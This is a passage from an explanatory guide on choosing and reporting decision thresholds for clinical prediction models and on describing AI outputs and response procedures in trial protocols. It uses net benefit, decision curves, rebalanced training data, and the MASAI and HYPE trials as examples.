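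The benefit of finding a cancer is the harm of missing it minus the harm that remains when it is found, 95 − 15 = 80. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Authors can easily forget to subtract the 15. That mistake makes little difference here, but it would matter more if treatment worked less well. If 75% of women with a detected cancer still died or became severely ill, the benefit would fall to 20 and the threshold would rise to 5 / 25, or 20%.

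The formula assumes the model is well calibrated. If it is not, the best cut-off also depends on how common the condition is and on the model's sensitivity and specificity at each candidate cut-off.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The weight that net benefit gives to false positives comes from the same two quantities. If a model leads to *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives among *n* people, its total value compared with treating nobody is *B* × *TP* − *H* × *FP*. Dividing by *n* and by *B* gives

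net benefit = *TP* / *n* − (*FP* / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea of net benefit to Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher, who subtracted the "loss" from false positives from the "profit" on true ones. Dividing by the profit makes the measure practical, because many clinicians can compare the harm of a needless operation with the value of finding a cancer, though hardly anyone can put a number on that value. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, call this comparison an "exchange rate" and say it is fairly easy to specify by asking about common medical practice.

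Because people disagree about the exchange rate, *Decision Curve Analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotting the results. To draw a decision curve, a researcher takes a threshold such as 5%, counts the true and false positives at that threshold, calculates net benefit using the odds for 5%, and repeats this for the other thresholds. The plot also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. The model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve is above both. Vickers and Elkin tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, and it identified the range of thresholds in which a model was useful.

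Moons and colleagues reproduce a decision curve for QRISK2, a British model of cardiovascular risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, the net benefit of its 2011 version in men was 0.005 higher than that of an older equation based on the Framingham score. This equals finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no extra false positives. For women, the older equation was no better at that threshold than using no model.

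The horizontal axis of a decision curve should cover only thresholds that a reasonable person might hold. Moons and colleagues see little justification for including 80% on a curve for prostate biopsy, because that would mean some men with a 75% probability of cancer would not consider a biopsy.

A decision curve also depends on what is counted as harm. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a model that predicts in-hospital death among neurocritical care patients. The model appeared to have a positive net benefit, but nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk in the external data survived to discharge. The paper warns that the analysis does not account for the specific harm of wrongly predicting a death, which could lead doctors to give up on a patient too early. It calls its threshold "descriptive" and rules out using it to limit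 treatment. This is good reporting, but the threshold still has no action attached to it, and the paper says that future studies must define one.

### A worked example: excising a skin lesion at 80%

Cruz Rivera and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer. A protocol might specify excision "if the diagnosis is positive and the probability is >80%". They use this threshold to illustrate the detail a protocol needs, not as clinical advice.

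If the 80% is a calibrated risk, the odds are 80 to 20, so *H* is four times *B*. The rule therefore treats a needless excision as four times as bad as a missed melanoma. Under this rule, a patient with a 75% chance of melanoma would not have the lesion removed. Few dermatologists or patients would agree to that, since a needless excision usually leaves a small scar and a missed melanoma can kill.

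Now compare this threshold with one of 10%, using invented results for 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas.

| | Excise at 80% | Excise at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas excised | 60 | 95 |
| Melanomas missed | 40 | 5 |
| Needless excisions | 6 | 250 |
| Lesions classified correctly | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| Net benefit if one melanoma is worth 9 needless excisions | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| Net benefit if one needless excision is as bad as 4 missed melanomas | 0.036 | −0.905 |

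The first net benefit row is calculated at a threshold of 10%, where the odds are 1 to 9, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. The 80% cut-off gives (60 − 6/9) / 1,000 = 0.059, and the 10% cut-off gives (95 − 250/9) / 1,000 = 0.067. The lower cut-off is better by the equivalent of finding about eight more melanomas per 1,000 lesions, although it classifies far fewer lesions correctly.

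A fair comparison of the two cut-offs must give a needless excision the same weight in both calculations. The 0.036 for the 80% cut-off and the 0.067 for the 10% cut-off were calculated with different weights, so they can't be compared directly.

The table also shows when each cut-off is preferable. Lowering the cut-off from 80% to 10% finds 35 more melanomas but leads to 244 more needless excisions, or about seven for each additional melanoma. The 10% cut-off is preferable for anyone who would accept more than seven, and otherwise the 80% cut-off is. A cut-off in between might suit a clinic better still, which is a reason to report results for more than two.

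### Why a statistical optimum is not enough

Many researchers choose the threshold from the data, commonly by maximising Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) distinguish accuracy, which Youden's index measures, from utility, which a decision curve measures.

Youden's index implies a valuation of consequences, even though it has no term for them. In the lesion example, each additional melanoma found raises sensitivity by 1/100, and each additional needless excision lowers specificity by 1/900. The index therefore gives one melanoma found the same weight as nine needless excisions, because there are nine times as many benign lesions as melanomas. The index is 0.593 for the 80% cut-off and 0.672 for the 10% cut-off, exactly ten times the net benefits at a 10% valuation. This ratio is constant only because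 the chosen valuation happens to equal the share of lesions that are melanomas, which is also 10%.

In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, the index would weight one missed melanoma the same as only 2.3 needless excisions, although the harm from each would not have changed. It would also give the same weights whether a positive result led to an operation or a second photograph.

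Minimising the number of errors has a similar flaw, because it weights false positives and false negatives equally. Wynants and colleagues report how ADNEX performs at several cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Reason for it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Harms and benefits | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | | 93% | 80% |
| 31% | Fewest errors in the data | 88% | 85% |
| 41% | Share of women with cancer | 83% | 88% |
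| 50% | | 76% | 90% |

In 1,000 such women, 410 would have cancer. The 31% cut-off would find about 361 of the cancers and lead to 89 needless operations, while the 6% cut-off would find about 402 and lead to 230. If one cancer found is worth 16 needless operations, as Wynants and colleagues estimate, the net benefit is about 0.355 at the 31% cut-off and 0.387 at the 6% cut-off. Operating on every woman without using a model would give 0.373, so on these values it is better than using the 31% cut-off, even though that cut-off makes the fewest errors.

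A cut-off chosen from the data also varies from one sample to the next, and usually performs worse on new patients. For a perfectly calibrated model, the fewest errors should occur at a cut-off of 50%. In the ADNEX data they occurred at 31%, because women with predictions between 31% and 50% had cancer more often than the model predicted. A different dataset could easily have given another figure.

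The same problem affects cut-offs for single measurements. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* examined why studies disagree about the best cut-off for measures such as ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Almost all of the disagreement came from differences between studies in their patients' average values. The most statistically significant cut-off had no bearing on the best cut-off for treatment.

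Round-number thresholds are easy to remember, but they put patients whose values fall between the round number and the best treatment threshold at avoidable risk. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives the example of two widely used intensive care scores that have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. A model's threshold of 20% or 50% may also have been chosen because it is round, which is why item 15 covers the threshold's source.

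### Rebalanced training data

The lesion example assumed that 80% was a true probability, but it may not be, because developers often alter the mix of patients in their training data. When a condition is rare, a model can do well on the usual training measures while hardly ever predicting it. To prevent this, some developers discard records of patients without the condition, duplicate records of those with it, or create artificial cases. Item 13 requires authors to report why and how they used these class imbalance methods, and any later recalibration.

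The guidance warns that rebalancing makes the predicted probabilities too high. Suppose that 10% of lesions are melanomas, and a developer keeps all the melanomas but only one in nine of the benign lesions, so that each group makes up half of the training data. Take 100 lesions that look alike, 31 of them melanomas. Rebalancing leaves all 31 melanomas but only about 8 of the 69 benign lesions. A model trained on the remaining data would predict an 80% risk of melanoma for lesions of this kind (31 of 39), although the true risk is 31%.

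In general, this change multiplies the odds by nine.

| True risk | Odds | Odds after rebalancing | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 | 50% |
| 31% | 0.45 | 4.0 | 80% |

If nobody recalibrated the skin cancer system, "excise above 80%" would mean excising above a true risk of 31%. This implies that a needless excision is a little under half as bad as a missed melanoma, which still gives a scar a lot of weight but is no longer absurd. Conversely, a clinic that read about the 10% threshold and applied it to the uncorrected output would excise lesions with a true risk as low as 1.2%.

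The problem will show up in a calibration plot but not in the c statistic. Dividing the odds by nine corrects it in this simple example, but artificial cases may distort the probabilities in less regular ways. A paper should also state whether its threshold applies to the output before or after recalibration, because readers cannot interpret the threshold otherwise. Item 13 does not explicitly require this.

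Discarding patients has another cost, which the guidance mentions under sample size. In the example the developer throws away 800 of every 1,000 lesions.

### Reporting performance at the threshold

Item 12e covers the measures and plots authors used to assess the model and why they chose them. Item 23a covers the results, with confidence intervals, for the whole population and for key groups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. Authors should state which data each figure comes from.

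The guidance calls for reporting at least discrimination and calibration, including a calibration plot. It mentions decision curves among the plots but doesn't include them in this minimum. A paper could therefore complete both checklist items by reporting a c statistic and a calibration plot and recommending excision at 10%, without reporting how many melanomas the model finds at that threshold.

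Readers need the counts of true and false positives and negatives at each recommended threshold, because they can use them to calculate the other performance measures at that threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that researchers quite often report a model's sensitivity without the threshold. The figure is then meaningless, because sensitivity changes with the threshold. ADNEX, for example, has a sensitivity of 98% at one threshold and 76% at another.

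Confidence intervals matter most in small groups. If a model finds 60 of 100 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 69%. If only 10 of those melanomas were in people with dark skin and the model found 6, its sensitivity in that group is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The model might therefore miss most melanomas in people with dark skin, and readers couldn't tell this from a paper that reported only the 60%.

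Under item 12e, authors who compare models must also explain how they judged which was better. Some use net reclassification improvement, which measures how often a new model moves patients into a more suitable risk group. Moons and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to the thresholds between groups and so open to manipulation. In their example, researchers added a blood test to a model for deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg), with a threshold of 25%. The test moved a net 97 of 416 patients with a clot into the high-risk group, and a net 111 of 1,670 patients without a clot out of that group. Net reclassification improvement is the sum of these two proportions, about 0.3. With a single threshold, it equals the change in Youden's index, so it also ignores consequences. Net benefit at 25% rose by 0.064, equivalent to finding about 64 more clots per 1,000 patients with no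 more false positives.

A net benefit analysis needs a description of the decision as well as a formula and a plot. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* gives the net benefit formula and compares its models with treating everyone and treating no one, so the calculation is easy to check. But its account of the method describes the decision only as, for example, "treatment", and a reader needs to know which treatment to judge whether a given exchange rate is reasonable.

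### One threshold or a range

There is a serious case against publishing a single threshold. Patients differ in how they weigh a scar against a small risk of cancer, and doctors tend to weigh these differently from patients. False positives do more harm where specialists have long waiting lists, because they delay care for people who need it. Clinics may also differ in what they do after a positive result.

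Experts also disagree about where to set thresholds. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the level of risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a US government task force later raised it. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a threshold is not part of a model, and that researchers can evaluate the same model at several thresholds. Some uses need no threshold. For example, a couple with fertility problems can use an estimate of their chance of pregnancy without anyone labelling it high or low.

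They also argue that developers should not fix a threshold before others have thoroughly tested the model, because choosing one properly requires an economic analysis as well as reliable performance figures. This is in some tension with item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, which covers thresholds only in development papers, when it is usually too early to settle them, even though the evidence is better by the time a model is evaluated.

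But a triage nurse cannot discuss values at length with every patient. Wynants and colleagues accept that emergency care needs risk groups tied to recommended actions. A trial also needs a fixed rule, or a way of setting one at each site, so that others can repeat the intervention. If a paper gives no threshold, hospitals will choose their own, perhaps less carefully than the developers would have.

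Reporting a range of thresholds, with reasons, meets most of these objections. Authors can ask clinicians and patients for the largest and smallest number of false positives they would accept to find one case, and convert the answers to thresholds. For ADNEX, accepting 16 needless operations per cancer corresponds to a threshold of 6%, and a more cautious person might go as low as 1%. For serious illnesses the upper limit is rarely above 50%, since most people consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. The range has to be narrow enough to be useful, because a paper that reports results from 1% to 50% without explaining who would prefer a low or high threshold leaves the choice to the reader.

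For the skin lesion model, a statement that meets item 15 and its guidance might read as follows. The details are invented.

> The model outputs the probability that a lesion is a melanoma. We trained it on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, then recalibrated it to a population in which 10% of lesions are melanomas. All thresholds refer to the recalibrated probability. We suggest excision at 10% or more. Below 10%, we suggest a repeat photograph after three months. We based this threshold on interviews with 12 dermatologists and 20 patients, who would accept between 4 and 19 needless excisions to remove one melanoma, corresponding to thresholds from 20% down to 5%. We report true and false positives and negatives at 5%, 10% and 20%, and a decision curve for the whole range. Clinics with long waits for surgery may prefer 20%.

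An evaluation paper could use almost the same wording. It would replace the sentence on training with one giving the source of the predictions, as item 12g requires, and add a sentence on whether the developers' threshold still seemed reasonable for the new patients.

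## Writing down what happens after each output

A threshold affects a patient only if somebody acts when the patient's score crosses it. A trial protocol therefore needs a written procedure for who does what after each possible output. SPIRIT-AI covers the output in item 11a (v) and the procedure in item 11a (vi).

### What the two items require

Authors specify the system's output under item 11a (v). Cruz Rivera and colleagues include diagnoses, probabilities, alarms, recommended actions, and actions the system carries out itself, such as changing the rate of a drug infusion. Their glossary adds heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the result. One system may produce several of these at once, and the protocol should list them all because a clinician might act on any of them.

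What the protocol has to explain depends on the form of the output. If the system gives a probability, the protocol needs to state the threshold for acting on it. An alarm has a threshold built in, but the person who hears it may not know what it is. If the system adjusts an infusion by itself, the protocol should state who watches it and who can switch it off. The protocol also needs to explain the scale of any score, since 9 out of 10 could mean a 90% chance of cancer or only that a scan looks more suspicious than most.

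Item 11a (vi) is a single sentence in the checklist, on how the outputs "will contribute to decision-making or other elements of clinical practice". The detail is in the accompanying explanation by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, so an author who uses only the checklist could miss most of it. The table lists the explanation's elements, with invented entries for the skin lesion model that suggests excision at 10%.

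| Element | What to describe | Skin lesion example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | The courses of action that an output can lead to | Excision, or a repeat photograph after three months |
| Entry thresholds | The output that puts a patient on each pathway | Excision at 10% or more, a photograph below 10% |
| Downstream interventions | Later tests and treatments that could affect the trial's outcomes | Laboratory examination of the lesion, and wider surgery if it is a melanoma |
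| Interaction with the output | How the user sees and handles it | The dermatologist examines the lesion before seeing the probability |
| Expertise | The skill needed to understand the output | A qualified dermatologist |
| Training and instructions | What the trial provides to help users interpret the output | A one-hour session and a printed guide |
| Comparison group | The information clinicians have without the AI, and how they use it to decide | Examination with a magnifying lens, then excision if the dermatologist suspects melanoma |

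Authors can easily leave out downstream interventions because they look like ordinary care. But if patients at one hospital wait three months for an excision and patients at another wait a week, the same AI output could lead to different results.

The explanation does not mention time limits, whether users must follow the output, or what they should do if there is no output. Other items partly cover these points. Item 11a (iii) covers poor or missing input data, including any change to the patient's care, and the general SPIRIT checklist has an item on monitoring adherence. Authors who answer each item on a different page can still leave a nurse without instructions for when the system gives no output. It is better to put the whole procedure in one place and refer to it from the other items.

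### Why a trial needs the procedure

Suppose that 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without treatment, and an alarm identifies 80 of them. Staff treat half of those 80 in time, and treatment prevents deterioration in one in four, so the alarm helps 10 patients. The same alarm would help 18 at a second hospital where staff treat 90% of the 80 in time. It would help only two at a third hospital where they treat 10%, and a trial there would probably find no benefit.

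The software is identical at all three hospitals. A protocol that describes only the software therefore doesn't describe the intervention, and another team can't repeat the trial. Readers also can't interpret a negative result, because the predictions may have been wrong, the staff may have ignored them, or the treatment may not have worked.

Positive results can be just as hard to interpret. If the AI group gets an alarm and a new treatment protocol, while the comparison group gets neither, any benefit could come from the protocol alone. Readers can spot this only if the authors describe what happened in both groups.

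### What the trial report adds

CONSORT-AI item 5 (vi) covers the same elements in the past tense. Liu and colleagues also require the report to disclose any difference between how people made decisions and what the protocol specified. Trialists cannot make this comparison if the protocol did not specify how people should respond to the output.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI for Medical Use* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides item 5 (vi) into four questions for checking reports. The questions cover downstream interventions, the expertise and training that users need, equivalent information for the comparison group, and departures from the protocol. They don't cover thresholds or pathways, although the item's explanation includes both, so a report could satisfy all four without stating the score at which anyone acted.

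Authors can report departures most clearly by counting them. For each type of output, they can give the number the system produced, the number that led to the planned action in time, the number staff overrode, and the number that got no response.

### Steps for writing the procedure

1. **List every possible output.** Include values between thresholds, repeated alarms, outputs that conflict with each other, and no output at all.
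2. **Assign an action to each.** "Continue usual care" is an action, and the protocol should state it.
3. **Assign a person to each action.** Use a role, such as "the nurse responsible for the patient", and name a substitute for when that person is busy.
4. **Set a time limit.** State when the clock starts, for example when the alarm sounds or when someone opens the result.
5. **State whether the action is binding or advisory.** If it is binding, list any exceptions.
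6. **Explain how staff record overrides.** Give them a short list of reasons to choose from, and state who reviews the records.
7. **Describe usual care in the same way.** Include the information clinicians have, the actions open to them, who takes those actions and how quickly.

The time limit depends on how far ahead the system predicts. If an alarm gives 10 minutes' warning, a rule that a doctor must attend within 30 minutes allows the doctor to arrive after the predicted event.

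Nurses who override an alert because they disagree with it can give a reason, but they can't report an alert they never noticed. The software should therefore log every alert, so that researchers can match alerts to actions and see which alerts got no response. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, and a form that treats it as one will probably discourage staff from filling it in.

Researchers can test a draft by giving it to a few clinicians outside the team, along with some invented outputs. If the clinicians choose different actions for the same output, the draft is still too vague.

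### Directive and assistive designs

A directive output names an action, such as "call the doctor", while an assistive output gives a risk or a finding and leaves the action to the clinician. SPIRIT-AI does not use these terms, but a protocol can't meet item 11a (vi) without making clear which kind of output the system gives. The protocol should also state whether the action is binding, because the clinician may be free to reject a directive output.

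Mammography trials have used both designs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader. The response to a high score was fixed in advance: an examination above a set score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

By contrast, the AI is assistive in a US trial that plans to include 400,000 examinations. UCSD's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* compares radiologists who have an AI decision-support tool with radiologists who don't. According to the registry details on BiotechHunter, the radiologist first sees a one-page AI report and then decides what to do. The report rates the overall risk as elevated, intermediate or low and scores individual lesions from 1 to 100.

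A directive design is easier to repeat, and researchers can count how often people departed from it. It also carries more risk if the output is wrong, and it depends on a threshold that suits every hospital in the trial. With an assistive design, clinicians can take account of things the software doesn't know, such as a patient's wishes. But the result depends heavily on which clinicians took part, and a doctor who ignores the score may not be departing from the protocol. Researchers still need to state which design a trial used, even if later evidence shows how the two designs affect decisions.

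Directive outputs make most sense where speed matters and an unnecessary action, such as asking a second radiologist to look at a scan, does little harm. The case for leaving the decision to a clinician is much stronger for surgery or stopping treatment. Many trials will need both approaches, with a different rule for each output.

### MASAI: a score that decides how many people read a scan

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place in the Swedish screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomised 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara.

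*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. A score of 10 therefore placed an examination among the most suspicious, and about 7% of the women who got it turned out to have cancer. The table gives the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, apart from 306 whose examinations had no score.

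| Score | What the radiologists did | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist read the examination | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist read it, with suspicious areas marked | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, without the extra-high-risk flag | Two radiologists read it, with marks | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, with the flag (threshold 9.8) | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive | 490 | 136 | 278 |

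The output had three parts: a score that determined the number of readers, a flag that came with a default action, and marks that served only to assist the radiologists. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had to read the images once before turning on the marks. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. If the software failed, the woman's images got ordinary double reading.

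Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected them to be more alert when they knew a scan was high-risk, and less likely to raise false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. A hospital that used the same software to assign readers but hid the scores would be using a different intervention.

They describe the comparison group equally well. Two radiologists read each examination without AI, the second could see the first one's assessment, and the same consensus meetings were available. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read, but only those with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group.

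Readers can compare the plan in the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), with the whole-trial figures in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| Plan | What happened in the AI group |
|---|---|
| About 10% of examinations are high-risk and get two readers | 7.2% were high-risk |
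| The top 1% get a flag | 1.2% got one |
| Radiologists recall flagged women by default, except for obvious false positives | Radiologists recalled 38.9% of them |
| The AI analyses every examination | The software failed on 342 |

The plan reads like a firm rule with a narrow exception, but the radiologists did not recall 61% of the flagged women. Perhaps most of those findings were obvious false positives, or perhaps the radiologists treated the rule as advice. Hernström and colleagues take the figure as a sign that radiologists should have the final decision, but they do not break it down by reason. The reasons matter to any hospital that wants to copy the procedure, because recalling all 655 flagged women would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group, an increase of roughly 36%.

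The overall results favoured the AI group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group, with 772 and 765 false positives respectively. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. The results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

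| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading stayed within that limit, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

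These results are for the whole procedure, so the trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks, from knowing the score, or from having experienced radiologists read the low-risk scans. The results also don't support having nobody read the low-risk scans. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested that approach in another trial, and it did not meet their standard for being as good as double reading.

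### HYPE: an alarm with a treatment protocol

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with complications, but it is uncertain how many of them it causes. Alarms that sound after the pressure has fallen may come too late. In a randomised trial of 1,598 patients, extra alarms for a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg did not reduce patients' exposure to low pressure.

The HYPE trial, at a hospital in Amsterdam, tested an earlier warning. Its software, the Hypotension Prediction Index, analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and gives a number from 0 to 100. The alarm sounded at 85, which is an index value and not necessarily an 85% chance of low pressure. Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues (2022) write in *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* that the software can arguably predict low pressure up to 15 minutes ahead.

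The trial's protocol is Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues (2019), *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*. The trial combined the alarm with guidance that helped the anaesthetist work out why the pressure was about to fall and choose a treatment, such as fluids or a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The comparison group got standard care. Anaesthetists in both groups aimed to keep the mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more. The trial defined low pressure as less than 65 mmHg for at least a minute, according to CTSNet's *A Machine Learning Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*.

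The researchers randomised 68 patients, 34 to each group. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) reports that the median patient had low blood pressure for 8 minutes with the alarm and 33 minutes with standard care. OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020) reports that episodes of high blood pressure did not increase, so the treatment did not overshoot. Two patients in the standard-care group and none in the alarm group had fatal complications, but these numbers are far too small to show an effect on deaths.

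The difference is large for a small trial, but it can't be credited to the AI alone, because one group had both an alarm and a treatment protocol while the other had neither. Anaesthetists who follow a clear protocol might keep blood pressure up without any prediction.

A second trial shows how much the response matters. Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2019), in *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, planned to test the same index in moderate- to high-risk surgery. In their results, published in 2020, patients whose anaesthetists had guidance from the index had as much low blood pressure as patients whose anaesthetists did not. Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The team suggested that the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or people ignored the alerts. Patients had less low blood pressure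 in the episodes where clinicians intervened, but this is weak evidence that intervening helped, because those episodes may have been easier to treat.

Later studies also combined the index with a treatment plan. Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, and Frassanito, Giuri and colleagues (2023) did it in a randomised trial in gynaecological cancer surgery, *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension*. In goal-directed therapy, anaesthetists give fluids and drugs to reach set targets for the patient's circulation.

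*Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* (Šribar, Sokolović Jurinjak and colleagues, 2023) better isolates the AI's contribution, because both groups got goal-directed treatment and only one had the index. But it had just 34 patients, all having chest surgery. Sidiropoulou and colleagues called the early trials promising and wanted larger ones to show whether the index improves patients' recovery.

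Both trials do well on the elements of item 11a (vi). The HYPE protocol came out a year before SPIRIT-AI, so it could not have been based on the checklist.

| Element | MASAI | HYPE |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Met: one reader, two readers, or recall by default | Met: find the cause, then treat it |
| Entry thresholds | Met: 10 for a second reader, 9.8 for the flag | Met: an index of 85 |
| Downstream interventions | Partly met: consensus meetings and recall, but little on the tests after recall | Met: a treatment protocol |
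| Interaction with the output | Met: scores visible from the start, marks hidden at first | Met: the alarm prompts the anaesthetist to use the guidance |
| Expertise | Met: breast radiologists, with over two years' experience for reading alone | Met: anaesthetists |
| Training and instructions | Partly met: instructions on marks and recall, but no account of training | Met for instructions: a diagnostic guide |
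| Comparison group | Met: double reading with the same consensus meetings | Partly met: the same pressure target, but no equally detailed account of how anaesthetists decided on treatment |

### Rewriting a deficient sentence

Suppose a protocol for the ward sepsis model contains only this sentence: "The model's score will be available to ward staff to support clinical decision-making." It names the output and its users only vaguely. The table gives a full procedure to replace it, with invented thresholds and times.

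| What the sentence leaves out | Replacement text |
|---|---|
| Form of the output | The model displays the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. |
| Action at 10% or more | The patient's nurse calls the duty doctor within 15 minutes of the estimate appearing. The doctor examines the patient within 30 minutes of the call. |
| Action from 5% to under 10% | The nurse repeats the vital signs within one hour. |
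| Action below 5% | The nurse continues the usual observations. |
| Action if there is no estimate | The nurse relies on the early warning score and reports the fault to the trial team by the end of the shift. |
| Repeated high estimates | If the doctor has examined the patient in the past four hours, the nurse calls again only if the estimate has risen by 10 percentage points or the nurse is worried. |
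| Substitute | If the nurse is busy, the nurse in charge of the ward makes the call. |
| Binding or advisory | The call at 10% is binding unless the patient is already receiving treatment for sepsis or has declined it. The doctor's choice of tests and treatment is not bound by the estimate. |
| Downstream interventions | The doctor uses the hospital's sepsis checklist, which covers blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids. |
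| Overrides | A nurse who does not call selects a reason on the screen. The software logs every estimate, and the trial team checks the log against the call records each week. |
| Expertise and training | Registered nurses complete a 30-minute session on the meaning of the estimate and practise with six sample cases. |
| Comparison group | Nurses do not see the estimate. They call the duty doctor within 15 minutes if the early warning score is 5 or more, a rule that also applies in the AI group. Doctors have the same 30-minute limit and use the same sepsis checklist. |

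## Reporting the conditions under which the output holds

Under the ward sepsis procedure, a nurse calls the duty doctor when the estimate reaches 10%. Researchers would have tested that threshold on one version of the software, with fairly complete vital signs, on particular wards, and with nurses who had some training. After a software update, or on a ward where nurses skip temperature readings at night, the same threshold may pick out different patients. An instruction to act at a given threshold is therefore incomplete unless authors also report the software version, input quality, setting and users it applies to.

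| Condition | SPIRIT-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and equipment | 9 | 16, 22 |
| Version of the system | 11a (i) | 22, as part of describing the full model |
| Input that makes a patient eligible | 10 (ii) | No exact match |
| How staff obtain and select the input | 11a (ii) | 27b, in part |
| Poor or missing input | 11a (iii) | 27a |
| Users who handle the input | 11a (iv) | 27b |
| Performance errors | 22 | No exact match |
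| Access to the system | 29 | 22 |

TRIPOD+AI items 22, 27a and 27b apply only to papers that develop a model. Item 16 also applies to evaluation papers, but it covers differences from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. Therefore, if a hospital tests somebody else's model with less experienced staff, no item requires it to mention the difference.

### Version, site, users and errors

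Under SPIRIT-AI 11a (i), authors state which version the trial will use and whether earlier studies used the same one. If they didn't, the authors describe what changed and why.

A version number may not be enough to identify the model. Some hospitals fine-tune their software by training it further on their own records, so two hospitals with the same version can get different scores for the same patient. Cruz Rivera and colleagues put fine-tuning under item 9, along with requirements such as a particular manufacturer's device, special computing hardware or a cloud connection. An author who reads item 9 as a list of equipment will probably leave fine-tuning out.

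SPIRIT-AI item 11a (ii) covers how staff acquire, select and process the input, and 11a (iv) covers their role in handling it and the expertise they need. Suppose a pathologist chooses which area of a tissue slide the software assesses for cancer. A trainee might choose a different area and get a different score. Unless the protocol specifies how to choose the area, nobody can tell whether a missed cancer was due to the software or the choice of area. TRIPOD+AI item 27b has similar requirements for models in routine use.

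SPIRIT-AI (item 22) requires trial protocols to describe any plans to identify and analyse performance errors, or to justify having none. Investigators decide what counts as an error, which could range from a small loss of accuracy to a missing output. In a sepsis trial, they might review every patient who developed sepsis but whose predicted risk never reached the 10% threshold. If most of these patients came from one ward with old monitors, the review has identified a previously unlisted condition under which the threshold is unreliable.

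SPIRIT-AI item 29 and TRIPOD+AI item 22 cover access to the model, which other researchers need to check what is reported. Neither item requires a company to publish its model. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)*, authors who cannot make a model public should say so and give any conditions for access.

### One unreadable scan, two items

Reviewers can easily confuse SPIRIT-AI 10 (ii) with 11a (iii), because both involve a minimum standard for the input. Item 10 (ii) applies before randomisation and determines who enters the trial. Item 11a (iii) covers what happens when the input for a patient in the trial is poor or missing.

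A woman with suspected lung cancer may meet all the criteria for participants, including being able to lie flat for a CT scan. If she coughs during the scan, the images may still be too blurred for the AI system.

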